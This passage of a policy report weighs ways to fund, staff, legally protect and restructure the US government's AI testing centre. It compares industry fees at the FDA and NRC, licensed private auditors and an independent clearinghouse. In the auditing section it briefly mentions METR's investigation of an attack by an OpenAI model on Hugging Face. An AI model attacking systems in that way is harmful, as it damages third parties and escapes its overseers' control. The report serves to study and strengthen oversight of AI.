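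| Duty to publish | Freedom to report | Any duty to act on the findings |
| Legal right to test models | Model access | Staff who can use it |
| Private auditors | Extra testing | Officials who can check the auditors |

### Money from Congress, the department and donors

A larger appropriation is the simplest remedy and the best way to pay for permanent posts, but it has to be much larger to change what the centre does. Bullock told Transformer that with $20 million the centre could do roughly what it does now, a little better and a little more often. The Institute for Progress wants the president to request the full $84 million for fiscal 2028. Congress could ignore the request, but the request would give appropriators a higher figure to negotiate over.

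The Commerce Department could act sooner by moving money within NIST. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory does AI work that overlaps with the centre's, so the centre could take over some of those projects along with their funding. The department also has a Nonrecurring Expenses Fund, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year. The fund would suit one-time costs such as secure computers or a new set of tests, but it is a poor way to pay salaries, for the same reason that the centre's two-year loan was. A new commerce secretary could reverse any of these transfers.

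Donors might also pay for some things. The EPIC Act, a bill introduced twice in Congress, would create a non-profit foundation to support NIST with money from companies and philanthropists. The foundation could run fellowships or joint projects more flexibly than a federal agency can. But the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* expresses doubt that a foundation could provide large-scale technical capacity year after year. The most likely corporate donors are also the companies whose models the centre tests, so the foundation would need strict rules about what their money could pay for.

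### Fees on the companies

Two American regulators get much of their money from the industries they regulate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) charges about $300 an hour for reviews and inspections, plus about $5 million a year for each operating reactor. These fees cover more than four-fifths of its budget. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charges more than $4 million to review a typical application for a new drug. Industry fees pay for about two-thirds of its work on human drugs.

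The FDA is the better evidence that fees can build capacity. Congress introduced the agency's drug fees in 1992, when companies were complaining about slow reviews. According to a 2002 report by the Government Accountability Office, the number of staff reviewing drugs then rose from about 1,300 to about 2,300 in eight years, and the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months to 14. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in a 2003 *Health Affairs* study that the larger staff explained the faster reviews, wherever the money came from. Tax money could therefore have had the same effect, if Congress had been willing to spend it.

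Researchers disagree about whether the fees made drugs less safe. FDA officials negotiate review deadlines with the industry every five years as part of renewing the fees. In 2008 Carpenter and two co-authors reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved just before a deadline were several times as likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. The FDA disputed their data, and the number of withdrawn drugs was small. An earlier study by Ernst Berndt and colleagues had found no significant rise in withdrawals after the fees began. If there is a problem, it seems to come from the deadlines rather than the fees, and an AI office could adopt either one without the other.

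A case from nuclear regulation suggests that officials can become too sympathetic to a company whoever pays them. In 2001 Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio postpone a safety inspection. A few months later workers found that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The commission's inspector general concluded that staff had allowed the delay largely to spare the plant's owner the cost of an early shutdown. The commission's fees probably had little to do with the decision, because the plant owed its annual fee either way.

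Fees don't guarantee a stable budget either. The NRC's staff fell from about 4,000 in 2010 to fewer than 3,000 a decade later, after an expected surge in reactor construction didn't happen. Congress still sets the commission's spending each year, and the fees mostly repay the Treasury.

If five developers shared the US centre's $84 million equally, each would pay $16.8 million a year, less than a power company pays in annual fees for four reactors. The alternative is to charge in proportion to revenue. The revenues here are invented:

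| Developer's revenue | Equal fee | Fee in proportion to revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $50bn | $16.8m | $42.0m |
| $30bn | $16.8m | $25.2m |
| $10bn | $16.8m | $8.4m |
| $8bn | $16.8m | $6.7m |
| $2bn | $16.8m | $1.7m |

The equal fee would take 0.03% of the largest company's revenue but 0.84% of the smallest's. A proportional fee is fairer, but the office would then get half its money from one company, which is safe only if that company has to pay. The owner of a nuclear plant has to pay the regulator because the plant needs a licence to operate. No such licence exists for AI models in the United States, and if the largest company left a voluntary scheme, the office would lose half its income.

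This is a problem for a proposal that Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published in July 2026. He wants a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which American brokers fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. Within days, the White House was reportedly reviewing a similar plan, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026). Vinh Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer and Elham Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser, so they know the agencies that would be involved.

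They compare industry funding with the fees that credit-rating agencies took, before the 2008 financial crisis, from the companies whose debt they rated. They would let AI companies pay for shared testing tools but keep industry money away from whoever decides what counts as safe. They also want each agreement to combine several years of funding with access to models, including unreleased ones, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. This is a sensible improvement on a purely voluntary fee, although a company could still refuse to sign the next agreement.

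### Hiring people the civil service cannot usually get

Under the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the bill to put the centre into law would let the commerce secretary hire up to 15 scientists and engineers outside the usual rules and pay them as much as the vice president's official salary, which is a little under $300,000. That is about 50% more than the ordinary federal pay ceiling in Washington. Paying all 15 the maximum would cost only about $1.4 million a year more than paying them at the ordinary ceiling.

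The rule would help, but it would not close the pay gap with industry. Mahmood puts the median pay of software engineers at AI companies above $500,000, and the Federation of American Scientists estimates that senior researchers earn at least five times the federal cap. The limit of 15 would be less restrictive at the current budget, because it is more than half of the 28 people the appropriation could employ. It is only a tenth of the 148 in the Institute for Progress's four workstreams, so Congress would need to raise the limit if it gave the centre a much larger budget.

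Short postings avoid some of the pay problem, because people may accept a lower salary for a year or two. The US Tech Force, which the government's personnel office announced in December 2025, is meant to place 1,000 technologists in federal agencies for one or two years. More than 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month, though many of them may not be able to test a frontier model or may not accept a job offer. Mahmood suggests giving the centre preferential access to these fellows. He also proposes a reserve of technologists who would work for the government for up to 130 days a year and keep their private jobs.

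The reserve would suit the Pentagon, where Mahmood wants to try it first, better than a testing office. At a testing office, an engineer from one AI company could examine a rival's unreleased model and then go back to work on a competing one. Secondments from universities and non-profits raise fewer conflicts of interest, and federal law already allows the two employers to share the cost. The Institute for Progress regards such secondments as a stopgap that could not staff even its minimal version of the centre. Staff on short postings also take their experience away when they leave. The UK institute has used high pay and quick hiring to build a more permanent team.

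A federally funded research and development centre would go further. It works for one government sponsor over the long term, but a university, company or non-profit runs it, so civil service pay and hiring rules do not apply. The California Institute of Technology, for example, runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. The Federation of American Scientists wants the Commerce Department to sponsor one for AI. A small version, with dozens of researchers, would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For a larger one, the federation points to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million.

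Setting up such a centre takes about 18 months, a long time in a field where Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.1 in about five. The federation also reports that some existing centres have drifted beyond their missions and that sponsoring agencies have renewed contracts without properly assessing the alternatives. When the Energy Department tightened its oversight, critics complained of micromanagement.

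The research centre could not replace the US testing centre, because federal rules require a sponsor to have enough in-house expertise to evaluate the work. The research centre would also be subject to political control if the department decided what it could publish.

### What a statute would and would not protect

Transformer doubts that even a budget as large as the UK institute's would give the US centre the authority it needs, since nobody in government or at the companies has to listen to it. The June dispute over Fable 5 supports that doubt, because the centre's tests seem to have had little influence on the outcome.

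H.R. 9363 would make the centre harder to abolish and give its director a place in any interagency White House process on AI policy. The director could also send assessments straight to the National Security Council. In the June dispute, these changes might have put the centre's evidence in front of more of the right people, but they would not have helped much if, as seems likely, the real decision came from informal conversations among the president's advisers.

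The bill does little about the centre's other weaknesses. Developers would still choose whether to sign testing agreements, and the centre would have no power to regulate them. The director "may" publish evaluations, but a superior could still order the director not to. The section would also expire five years after enactment. If it became law in December 2026, the centre would lose its legal basis in December 2031, early in the last year for which the bill authorizes money.

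One clause could make oversight harder. It would bar governments at every level from using information that a developer gave the centre as a basis for regulating the related activity, and the centre could not publish that information without the developer's consent. These limits should make developers more willing to share awkward facts. But if a developer told the centre about a dangerous flaw, a state regulator might have to discover the flaw independently before acting. The wording also leaves some doubt about whether a developer could block publication of the centre's own test results if they revealed something the developer had shared.

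Congress could protect publication more firmly by requiring an unclassified summary of every evaluation within, say, 60 days. An official who wanted to withhold one would have to explain why to Congress in writing. For sensitive results, Nguyen and colleagues suggest publishing ratings, giving findings to the developer in confidence, and classifying the details of dangerous abilities. They want the rules in place before the first classified finding, because officials tend to stretch secrecy when nobody has defined it. However, compulsory publication might lead companies to share less with the centre for as long as sharing is voluntary.

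A legal right to test models would remove that problem. At present, companies grant access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements. Congress could require any developer above a certain size to provide an unreleased version of a model, and a version without safeguards, before selling the model in the United States. The EU's experience suggests that such a right is of limited use without enough testers. The right would also make the office a very attractive target for spies, since the office would have access to every leading company's unreleased models. Its budget would have to include security from the start.

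### Would the centre do better outside NIST?

Moving the centre is a less certain remedy. H.R. 9363 permits but does not require a study of whether to make it a separate agency within the Commerce Department or attach it to another of the department's agencies. The draft Great American AI Act would take it out of NIST but keep it in the department. A separate agency would have its own budget line and a more senior head, which might help in disputes with the Treasury or the NSA. But it would have to build its own personnel, legal and computing services, and it would lose NIST's reputation for careful measurement.

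The Energy Department is better equipped for weapons-related testing because it already has classified laboratories and supercomputers, but its culture of secrecy would be a disadvantage for a centre whose work is mainly unclassified. The argument for moving the centre out of the Commerce Department altogether is that the department's mission of promoting growth can conflict with safety. But White House officials stopped the centre's reports, and they could have given the same order to an office in any department.

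Making the centre an independent agency might not solve this either. The Federation of American Scientists argues in its proposal for an evaluation clearinghouse that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. It therefore wants private auditors to do more of the work, under public supervision.

### Licensed auditors and a clearinghouse

Supporters of private auditing want the government to set safety standards and license expert organisations to check whether AI systems meet them. Companies that opted in would get a trusted label and more legal certainty, according to *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* by Fathom, which campaigns for this model. California legislators passed SB 813, a bill to certify such verifiers by 2028, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). The Great American AI Act would instead require the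 largest developers to use licensed auditors.

Private auditors could add skilled people quickly, because they can pay market salaries. But there may be few such auditors. Another of Fathom's articles, *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, concedes that demand from industry is still weak and that venture capitalists are reluctant to invest. A legal requirement would create demand immediately, but some of the first firms to meet it might have more expertise in compliance paperwork than in AI models.

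The voluntary pact of September 2026 calls for outside assessments but does not define who may carry them out or what makes them independent, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits, so she would benefit from stricter qualifications, but her examples are convincing. An auditor might agree to examine only the safest part of a system, or assess controls it had helped to design, and the developer could still say it had kept its promise.

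The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and others, would rule out some of these arrangements. AI companies could not own the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on their findings. Evaluators would keep full editorial control.

Even an honest evaluator may rely on the company it is investigating for resources. When METR investigated the attack by OpenAI's model on Hugging Face, it used $400,000 worth of tokens, and OpenAI supplied the credits. There is no sign that this affected the findings. The tokens cost more than an employee at the US centre does in a year, and 25 such investigations would use up the centre's appropriation. Few non-profits could pay for many of them either.

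The clearinghouse that the Federation of American Scientists proposes is meant to break this link between the company and the auditor it pays. It would choose the auditor, so no auditor could win business by being lenient. The companies' fees would also support new auditing firms, which could reduce reliance on METR. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests a similar pooled fund, managed independently.

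The weak point is that participation would be voluntary. A developer with something to hide could stay out, and one that disliked its assigned auditor could leave. Making it compulsory would solve this but would need an act of Congress. Nobody has tried the arrangement with frontier models, so the evidence for it comes mainly from other fields, such as company accounting, where an independent board oversees private auditors.

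A public office has to be able to repeat some of the audits itself. If it retested a fifth of them at random, an auditor that carried out five a year would have about a two-in-three chance of having at least one repeated. That would deter careless work at a fraction of the cost of repeating every audit. But the office would need people who could build the test, get the best performance out of the model and recognise a misleading result, which are the skills the centre is short of now. Without them, officials could check only whether an auditor had filled in the forms. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system might do more to protect AI companies than the public. Licensing by an office that cannot judge audits would be an example of such a system.

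### Who supports a larger office, and who objects

Support for a stronger centre crosses party lines. H.R. 9363's sponsors include the Republican chairman of the science committee and a Democrat (U.S. Congress, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, 2026). Mahmood, writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the president, wants Congress to give the centre $50 million to $100 million a year. OpenAI has also asked for more money for the centre.

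These supporters do not all want the same office. Mahmood's version would test models for threats to national security and send senior officials a quarterly report on competition with China. It would be a "front door" for companies seeking government help, including with deregulation, and would argue against foreign rules such as the EU AI Act. A centre that spent much of a $100 million budget on work other than testing might not test many more models than it does today. Supporters of safety testing should therefore care about how a bill divides the money as well as how much it provides.

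Opponents worry that a larger office would slow innovation. When Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act, some Republicans said that regulation could undermine innovation, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The worry is reasonable if the office can delay a release. A 30-day review matters to a company that brings out a new model every few months, and an office that finds one problem may be tempted to look for more. But an office with no power to block anything, like the one in H.R. 9363, can cause little delay. If an office does have that power, the FDA's experience suggests that more reviewers shorten the wait.

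The other common objection is that companies and private evaluators already do this testing. That is partly true, and even the Institute for Progress assigns few staff to measuring general abilities because industry already does it well. Repeating a test is more useful when a company has a reason to prefer one result, as Anthropic did when it compared Fable 5 with other models in June 2026.
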